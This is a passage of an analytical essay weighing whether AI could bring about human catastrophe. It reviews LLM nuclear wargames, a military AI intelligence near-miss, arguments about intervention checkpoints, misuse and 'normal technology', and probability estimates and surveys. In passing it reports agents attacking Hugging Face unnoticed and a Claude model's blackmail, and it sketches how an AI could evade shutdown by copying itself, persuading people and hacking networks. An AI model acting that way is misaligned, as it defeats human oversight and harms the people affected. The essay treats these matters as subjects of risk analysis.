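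Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave as leaders in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the heads of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

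Earlier studies found similar results with weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to small changes in the scenario.

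We can't infer from these games how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. The models may have treated the exercise as a strategy game, where caution tends to lose, and no real lives were at stake. But the games do undermine the hope that models have absorbed the human horror of nuclear weapons from the books they were trained on, or at least that they would act on it.

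Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a false report circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises their account, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it like any other.

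Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source told CNN that it had "almost started a war". The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Boarding a merchant ship would not necessarily have led to war with China. But the mechanism is plausible and requires no ill will. The analyst used AI to put the AI's own guess into the usual format, which removed the signs that might have made a reader doubt it.

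RAND's study of nuclear war considered a deliberate version of this, in which an AI deceives leaders with false technical data or signals. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that the full report treats such deception and unauthorised access to nuclear systems as serious risks, and denies only that the resulting war would kill everyone.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle. Russia joined neither statement. These promises are useful because they rule out the most obvious danger, a machine that launches missiles by itself. They offer less protection against what happened with the ship, where people made every decision but relied on mistaken information they had read. The 2022 commitment is better on this point because it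 covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out, but no outsider can verify what software an intelligence analyst uses.

A war of this kind could kill hundreds of millions of people, but like a flash war, it would be poor evidence that AI will be turned against humanity.

### Chances to intervene

People would probably notice a great deal before any of these disasters was complete. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this thought into a formal argument, which they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. It runs as follows:

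1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after the world has passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI at all, giving up control of the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the threat by deciding well at these points.

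The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest answer to the danger of a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues add in a footnote that by 2023 Schmidt saw AI as an existential risk himself, mainly because of malicious use.

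The conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the disaster. Premise 4 of the main argument, that nobody stops the system in time, could still be true if people missed every opportunity. The conclusion supports optimism only if people are likely to recognise at least one checkpoint and act on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous project has to get past five checkpoints, and people fail to stop it at each one half the time. If the failures are independent, the project gets through about 3 per cent of the time. With ten such projects in the world, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 27 per cent. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because the same pressure from a rival, or the same mistaken belief that a system is safe, could lead people to let a project through all five.

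Rapid progress makes the earliest checkpoint less reliable. Developers can decline to build a dangerous AI only if they know that they are about to build one. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new models have shown abilities that nobody had predicted, and that tools for interpreting a model's internal workings can give plausible but misleading explanations. AISI's network exercise went from unsolved to solved in about two months, faster than most legislatures can act. The physical checkpoints are slower because no one will automate the world's mines and chip factories in two months, so Richards and colleagues have a point that each major step would give people time to reconsider.

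Software is also much easier to hide than an industry. A model can copy itself or tamper with records without any visible sign, and none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human. In 2018, by contrast, atmospheric scientists reported an unexpected rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A plot to heat the planet would need hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas, so monitoring stations should detect it early, although they took about five years to detect the rise in CFC-11. A plot to spread a disease would need far less equipment and might give no warning until people fell ill.

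Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would stop a superintelligence once it exists. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion. A system that was brilliant at hacking but mediocre at dealing with people would be easier to stop. If abilities keep developing unevenly, people may face dangerous systems they can stop for some time before they face one they can't, and may learn from the experience.

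An AI needs data centres, whose staff can cut the power. But people increasingly depend on the AI too, and if it were running hospitals, payments and the electricity supply, turning it off would do serious harm. Officials would hesitate, and the delay would help the system. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered whether governments could counter a hostile AI that had already spread around the world by disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, or sending specialised AI tools to hunt it. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that he found all three options unreliable, hard to carry out and likely to do enormous damage themselves.

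The American government has at least begun to think about the problem through exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The AI also controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. By the time such a meeting takes place, most of the checkpoints for stopping the AI have already passed.

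A better approach might be to make the targets harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports optimism in a RAND paper that engineers can design practical safeguards for American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. The post observes that such defences would work against a rogue AI and also against a terrorist, hostile state or company using an obedient one. Training AI to be more obedient would not prevent that kind of misuse. It is unknown whether defenders could keep up with a superintelligent attacker.

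The most serious difficulty for the checkpoints argument is that states and companies racing each other may continue even after they notice the danger. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory paused. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies unwilling to stop then would stop when far more money was at stake. The letter is limited evidence, since nothing had yet gone badly wrong. A company whose own system had just attacked somebody would have a stronger reason to pause, but it would also have to trust its competitors to do the same.

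States have less reason than companies to trust each other and more to lose. A general who suspects that his country's military AI is unreliable may keep using it if he thinks the enemy's is better, because shutting it down in a crisis would look to him like disarming. This pressure affects the later checkpoints as much as the earlier ones, since a government trying to win would give its AI access to weapons and control over resources. Inspections and agreed limits on computing power could reduce the pressure, much as arms control treaties did for missiles, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a rival's software can do than to count missile silos.

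## Objections to the claim as a whole

Some critics don't dispute any single premise but think the whole discussion focuses on the wrong danger, though they disagree about which danger is the right one. In November 2026 WIRED interviewed experts from several fields, and Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises their answers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, feared catastrophic failures if operators used AI models to run nuclear systems. The biologist Steph Guerra, of RAND, feared that tools for planning experiments would help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expected AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called the race between the United States and China a struggle for dominance and wanted development to slow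 down. Natalie Foster, of the Economic Security Project, worried about workers, and John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, worried about students who no longer learn by working through problems themselves.

Most of them thought safeguards weren't keeping up with the technology, but they disagreed about what the safeguards should prevent. Guerra's concern about a pathogen and Bengio's about a struggle for dominance fit the version of the claim in which people misuse AI. DeNero's students would lose out even if nobody turned AI against anyone. Khlaaf complained that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence.

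### Extinction and present harms

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in a keynote speech that researchers worry about the wrong nightmares. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, someone in the audience replied that the immediate dangers she had raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already well known. She answered that she kept seeing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" instead. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* have made similar complaints, and Richards and colleagues would rather see work on existing problems, such as the use of facial recognition to track people. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

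1. Talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies to keep public attention on the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
3. It therefore does distract them.

This argument is about how to divide attention and money, so it doesn't contradict the claim. It could be sound even if AI were going to destroy humanity. Similarly, a town council may spend so much on flood defences that it neglects the roads, and the river may still flood.

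Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the argument is sound. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, almost eight times the 2022 figure, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but they did so while playing risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the first premise were true.

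There is also some evidence on whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from other concerns about AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that online searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown while existential risk became a popular subject. This is weak evidence, because both might have grown faster otherwise. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a more direct test in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In online experiments with more than 10,000 people, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more anyway.

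An experiment with headlines can't show how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their budgets, and an hour or a dollar spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some such tradeoffs exist. But The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, though scathing about the warnings of September 2026, acknowledges that they got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

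Present and future harms from AI also overlap. A government that uses facial recognition to follow dissidents is already using AI to serve a few people at the expense of the rest, so a law against it would reduce the danger of permanent subjugation as well as a present injustice. A biased hiring program has no such connection. The argument that future dangers distract from present harms is therefore more persuasive when work on discrimination competes for money with work on takeover by a rogue AI than when work on surveillance competes with work on tyranny.

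### Blaming people instead of machines

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writes that he is less afraid of AI killing humanity than of people using it to oppress and kill one another. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that many researchers agree with him. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

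Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and partisanship. The argument has four steps:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. We can therefore reduce the threat by correcting the relevant failings.
3. We have good reasons to correct those failings anyway.
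4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

Anyone who objects that the danger comes from people rather than AI concedes about half of the claim, since its misuse version is about people using AI against humanity. Someone who fears a dictator with an obedient robot army more than a rebellious machine still accepts the misuse version.

The argument is stronger when applied to loss of control. Human mistakes contributed to most of the incidents of 2026. OpenAI set its agents impossible exercises, and Anthropic and its supplier misunderstood each other about internet access. Better management would have prevented both. But the first premise is hard to test, because almost any disaster involves a human failing if we look far enough back. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and behave responsibly, but whose results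 are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But then the premise is true of every technology, and we can't use it to decide what to do.

The last step is the weakest, because people can only find out which of their mistakes are dangerous by studying how AI systems respond to them. Before July 2026, an engineer could reasonably have regarded an unsolvable test exercise as a waste of computing time. It became a security problem because of how the agents responded to it. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to correct their failings well enough, and that with a superintelligent system they would probably get only one chance.

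Still, the argument is right that fixing the AI is not enough, since only other people and institutions can deal with a malicious minister whose model obeys him.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan present the most developed alternative to the claim. They argue that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control.

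They argue, in part, that useful technology spreads slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, and most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. When hospitals adopted a more complex tool to detect sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases, although it had seemed accurate in its developer's own tests. *AI as Normal Technology*, the version of the essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, predicts that such experiences will keep adoption slow in high-consequence work.

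Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit. But a capable system gains power only if people give it power or fail to prevent it from taking some, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the best place to intervene. Engineers already know how to limit a program to the access its task requires, monitor it, and make it stop automatically when it crosses a threshold. By contrast, people who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

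The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that cautious hospitals are the wrong example, because the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, none of which has been slow to adopt AI. The Pentagon had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies when the reply appeared, and in 2026 an analyst's chatbot nearly caused American forces to board a Chinese ship.

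Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their essay explicitly leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. They are honest about this limit, but it excludes the most obvious example of a state training AI to do harm. They also describe only what they regard as the median outcome, so their view challenges the claim that disaster is probable much more directly than the claim that it is possible.

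AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, written after the Hugging Face attack, compares that view with events. It makes three large concessions: the view had given too little weight to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, had assumed too confidently that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the attack came from inside OpenAI's own tests.

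Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The agents' misconduct became public well before it came close to causing serious harm, and the agents were bad at hiding it. The public reacted fiercely. If dangerous behaviour always appears first in a clumsy form, people will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not yet clear whether companies will use that time.

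The evidence that AI agents are clumsy comes from agents that somebody caught, so it leaves out any that hid their actions well. This doesn't make secret misconduct likely, but we can't judge from the exposed agents how good the best ones are at hiding.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience to policies that rely on prevention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle strategy because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A criminal who obtains a powerful model still has to get past patched software and alert hospitals. This is sensible advice against criminals, terrorists and runaway agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that neither better training nor better control of a company's own agents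 would stop a malicious user. Resilience does less against a government, which may own the defences or be able to order them switched off. They also favour decentralisation, because they consider concentrated power a bigger problem than accidents, and this part of their policy matters most against a ruler who wants to subdue his own country.

### Whether superintelligence is a confused idea

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the word "superintelligence". They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, particularly across species, and that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who work with AI. Steven Pinker makes a related argument in a passage quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only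 through observation and experiment. He says people who predict doom mistakenly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. If these arguments are right, it makes little sense to fear a machine that is simply more intelligent than we are.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent than people in the same ordinary sense. The AI Futures Project makes the point with a 2017 parody that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since the answer for a snake or a balloon depends on whether one measures height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any reasonable standard.

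Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions help to answer the charge that the idea of a machine surpassing us in intelligence is meaningless. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Anyone can test these predictions, so it makes sense to ask whether a machine surpasses us in abilities that would help it gain power. The claim doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A system that was excellent at hacking, planning and deception could threaten people even if it was bad at writing poetry, and a tyrant could use one that was excellent at surveillance alone.

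But Pinker's second point still holds. Knowing more about a virus on paper doesn't let a machine predict how the virus will behave in a city. Defining a superintelligence as better than people at practically everything doesn't remove that limit or show that anyone will build one.

Khlaaf argues that predictions of extinction are unscientific. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether AI would cause extinction, but people can test the steps that a prediction relies on, and researchers already argue about those. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a scientist into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggests that an AI might use an automated laboratory and not have to trick anyone.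 Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks they underestimate the work. Assembling a virus requires the right temperature, order and environment, and he observes that if these were easy to get right, designing medicines would be very easy too. Experiments in automated laboratories could show who is closer to the truth. Khlaaf's objection is fair when a prediction names no steps.

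Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, is probably the best-known sceptic. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he says that any figure for the chance of doom is a wild guess and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a judgement about likelihood, so it assumes the idea has some meaning. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people receive. He rejects the machine takeover but shares part of the fear behind the misuse version, that a few people could use AI to control what everyone else knows.

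### Who gains from the warnings

AI companies have issued some of the loudest warnings about AI, and critics suspect their motives. The Contrarian argues that awe at a technology's power attracts funding, and that talk of what AI might decide to do distracts from what its makers are choosing to do now. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told Gulf News that doomsday stories help the leading companies recruit. TVW reports that other sceptics fear the warnings will lead to regulations that favour large companies over small competitors.

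One objection is that companies profit when people believe their products could end the world, so they would encourage the belief whether or not it was true, and we should therefore disregard it. That conclusion goes too far, because a motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a company's word less weight but isn't evidence that the company is wrong.

We also can't test the charge of greed against the companies' behaviour if both speeding up and slowing down count as evidence for it. Critics say that companies boast of dangerous machines to raise money, and when the same companies call for a slowdown, The Contrarian suggests that this could give them more time to profit before selling shares to the public.

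Employees who resign are a better test of whether the warnings are hype. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he also accused them of playing down how powerful their technology could become, which is the reverse of hype. Zvi's *AI #195*, published the day Anthropic sold shares to the public, lists a pledge by Coxon to donate his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, had already left OpenAI. The Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* names him among several researchers who left because they thought the company wasn't taking safety seriously enough.

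People seldom quit a leading AI company to help it sell more software, so these departures are good evidence of sincerity. They are much weaker evidence that the warnings are correct, because someone who has absorbed a mistaken belief from colleagues may resign over it just as readily as someone who is right. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes Coxon as a junior researcher and faults journalists for hardly questioning what he knew. It suggests that technology companies have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now believe it. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares a conference on advanced AI to a church service for someone else's faith.

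Executives' conduct is harder to interpret than that of staff who leave. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out in January 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive expected extremely powerful AI within one or two years, yet proposed starting with laws that only require transparency. He also worried about undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in his company. He may not fully believe his warnings, or he may believe them but be swayed more by competition and the need for money. In the second case, his company is an example of the race that makes premise 4 easier to believe.

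The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, objects to news coverage that treats industry insiders as the experts and puts their critics in a "sceptics box". She has a point, since a company can choose which of its tests to make public. Its claims about its own model should count for less than a test by people it doesn't employ. By that standard, the strongest evidence from 2026 includes AISI's record of what agents did in its exercises. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is nearly as strong, although its investigators needed OpenAI's permission to be there.

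## Whether the outcome is probable

Independent tests can establish what AI agents do now, but they can't directly measure the probability of something that has never happened. Researchers have tried to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into smaller questions about either what would have to go wrong or what could save humanity.

### Six things that would have to go wrong

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one route to catastrophe into six premises. They concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimates the chance of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

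1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
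5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The chance that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises.

The third and fifth premises lower the total the most. On the third, Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that companies have good reasons not to release systems they can't trust. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the defeat of everyone on Earth. He treats all of these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to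 40 per cent.

He also invites readers to substitute their own numbers. Companies already sell agents that plan, so a reader in late 2026 might treat the first two premises as nearly certain. His estimates for the other four multiply to about 10 per cent. Like the four premises of the main claim, they would have to average about 84 per cent each to make catastrophe more likely than not. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to raise the third and fourth, since hundreds of agents did something their developer never wanted, though the retraining that nearly eliminated blackmail in Claude is a reason to lower the third. Neither comes close to justifying 84 per cent for the fifth, because nobody has yet seen people try and fail to stop such a system.

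### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work from the other end. They begin with a short argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity, and they look for ways in which this could turn out to be false. They find four:

1. Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds a system powerful enough.
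2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us.
4. Oversight: some powerful systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Only one of the four stories has to come true for humanity to survive. The philosophers compare this to humanity tossing four coins in turn and stopping at the first head. Humanity is lost only if all four come up tails.

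They think each story faces serious difficulties. They argue that AI could be dangerous even if a technical plateau kept it from becoming superintelligent, because millions of systems with roughly human ability could do great harm if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. A ban requires rivals to give up something each of them wants. Alignment is difficult because companies want AI workers that advance one firm's interests over a long period, which already puts those workers in conflict with other people. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and it has to keep working. If it had even a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in a thousand years would be 63 per cent.

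A pessimist might think that each of the four stories has a 0.9 chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. It falls to about 6 per cent if each story has a 0.5 chance of failing, and to one in ten thousand for a strong optimist who puts each chance at 0.1. Because the four chances are multiplied, a ninefold difference between the pessimist and the optimist on each story becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction.

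Cappelen and colleagues also try less uniform numbers. Someone who has most faith in alignment might give the four stories chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent, leaving a 21.6 per cent chance of destruction. Someone who has most faith in a ban, but little in any of the four, might arrive at 47.9 per cent. The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of one kind of plateau or the other must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent to keep the risk down to 5 per cent.

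This is a good argument against dismissing the danger, but it doesn't establish that the danger is probable. Only the pessimist among these characters gets above 50 per cent. The total also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because it covers a few thousand years instead of about fifty and counts a drastic fall in population or a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction.

### Long chains, lists of escapes and linked premises

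Both methods multiply the chances of bad steps, but one tends to sound reassuring and the other alarming. Much of the difference comes from how people answer when they are unsure. Suppose someone distrusts all specific predictions and never gives one more than a 30 per cent chance. Asked about Carlsmith's six premises, she would put the chance of catastrophe at no more than 0.3⁶, which is less than a tenth of one per cent. Asked about the four survival stories, she would give each at least a 70 per cent chance of failing, so she would put the chance of catastrophe at no less than 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent.

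Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the total too low. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so the total falls whenever somebody divides a premise in two. Six premises at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent, and twelve give 7 per cent. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the premises, for example if scientists built a dangerous system out of curiosity when there was little incentive to do so. For that reason he calls his result a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions, so the agreement is weak evidence. Using very few premises can also hide how many separate things have to happen.

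A list of escapes has the opposite fault, because leaving one out amounts to giving it zero probability. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that readers could add other survival stories, and a fifth story with a 50 per cent chance would halve every total above. Partial successes can also help each other. A ban that collapsed after thirty years would fail as a cultural plateau, but researchers might have used that time to learn how to align later systems.

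Multiplying the chances that each of the four survival stories fails can understate the risk if the failures are linked. Suppose each story has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6 per cent. Now suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to keep in check, and that each story fails 90 per cent of the time if it is hard and 10 per cent if it is easy. Each story still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.6561 and 0.0001, or about 33 per cent. The first failure would be evidence that AI is hard to keep in check, and would raise the chance of a second failure from 50 to 82 per cent.

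Carlsmith and Cappelen's group both try to account for dependence between the steps by asking for the chance of each step given the ones before it, which is the correct method. But people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if several alarming things had already happened, so they tend to treat the steps as more independent than they are.

One step towards catastrophe can make the next less likely. A system that did a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments into acting, which is partly why Carlsmith gives his fifth premise only 40 per cent. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible ways a worldwide ban could come about.

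### Combining misuse with loss of control

Neither calculation covers the whole claim. Carlsmith explicitly excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Cappelen and colleagues say that a technical plateau must prevent both AI acting alone and terrorists using AI from destroying humanity. But they discuss alignment and oversight mainly in terms of the AI's goals, and say little about an AI that obeys a murderous owner.

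An estimate for the whole claim therefore has to combine the two versions, and simply adding them would count some catastrophes twice. For example, a ruler might order an AI system to crush his enemies, and the system might then escape his control and turn on everybody. That is misuse leading to loss of control. The correct sum is

P(misuse or loss of control) = P(misuse) + P(loss of control) − P(both).

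Adding the chance of catastrophe from misuse to the chance from loss of control counts catastrophes that involve both twice. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 4 per cent from misuse alone, 6 per cent from loss of control alone and 2 per cent from the two together. The totals are then 6 per cent for misuse and 8 per cent for loss of control, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent, not 14. If the two dangers were independent, they would overlap by only about half a percentage point. The overlap is probably larger than that, because a race between states makes both more likely.

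Another solution is to assign each catastrophe to its main cause, as Martin does, so that the categories can't overlap. This makes the addition simple, but someone has to choose a main cause for every mixed case, including the ruler who loses control of his weapon.

Making AI more obedient can reduce the chance of losing control of it but increase the chance of misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pointed out. If better training cut loss of control alone from 6 to 3 per cent but raised misuse alone from 4 to 6 per cent, the total would fall only from 12 to 11 per cent. Measuring only loss of control would make the training look far more effective than it was.

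### What researchers say in surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit or condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

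AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median estimate of the outcome's probability as 10 per cent and the mean as 18.3 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave the outcome at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent at least a 25 per cent chance, so at most about a quarter can have thought it more likely than not. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent, and takes the results as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

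The wording covers any way AI could cause the outcome, including deliberate misuse. It is unclear whether it includes a permanent dictatorship, because the dictator is human and would still have power. Other answers suggest that misuse worries more of these researchers than rebellion does. Portfolio reports that around 70 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, and a similar share about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46 per cent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the two risks most often chosen as a top-three concern for 2025 to 2030 were weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. But these answers measure concern, not probability, and people may worry most about what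 they expect soonest.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the 10 per cent figure. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. It invited people who had published at six academic venues, where the leading companies now publish less, so it probably reached too few of the people who build the most advanced systems. The respondents all answered well before the incidents of 2026. Their forecasts also depend on the wording of the question, in ways that are hard to reconcile. They gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but put the equivalent date for automating every occupation at 2098.

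Who answers can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the extinction question beforehand, and the average answer was 50.5 per cent. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

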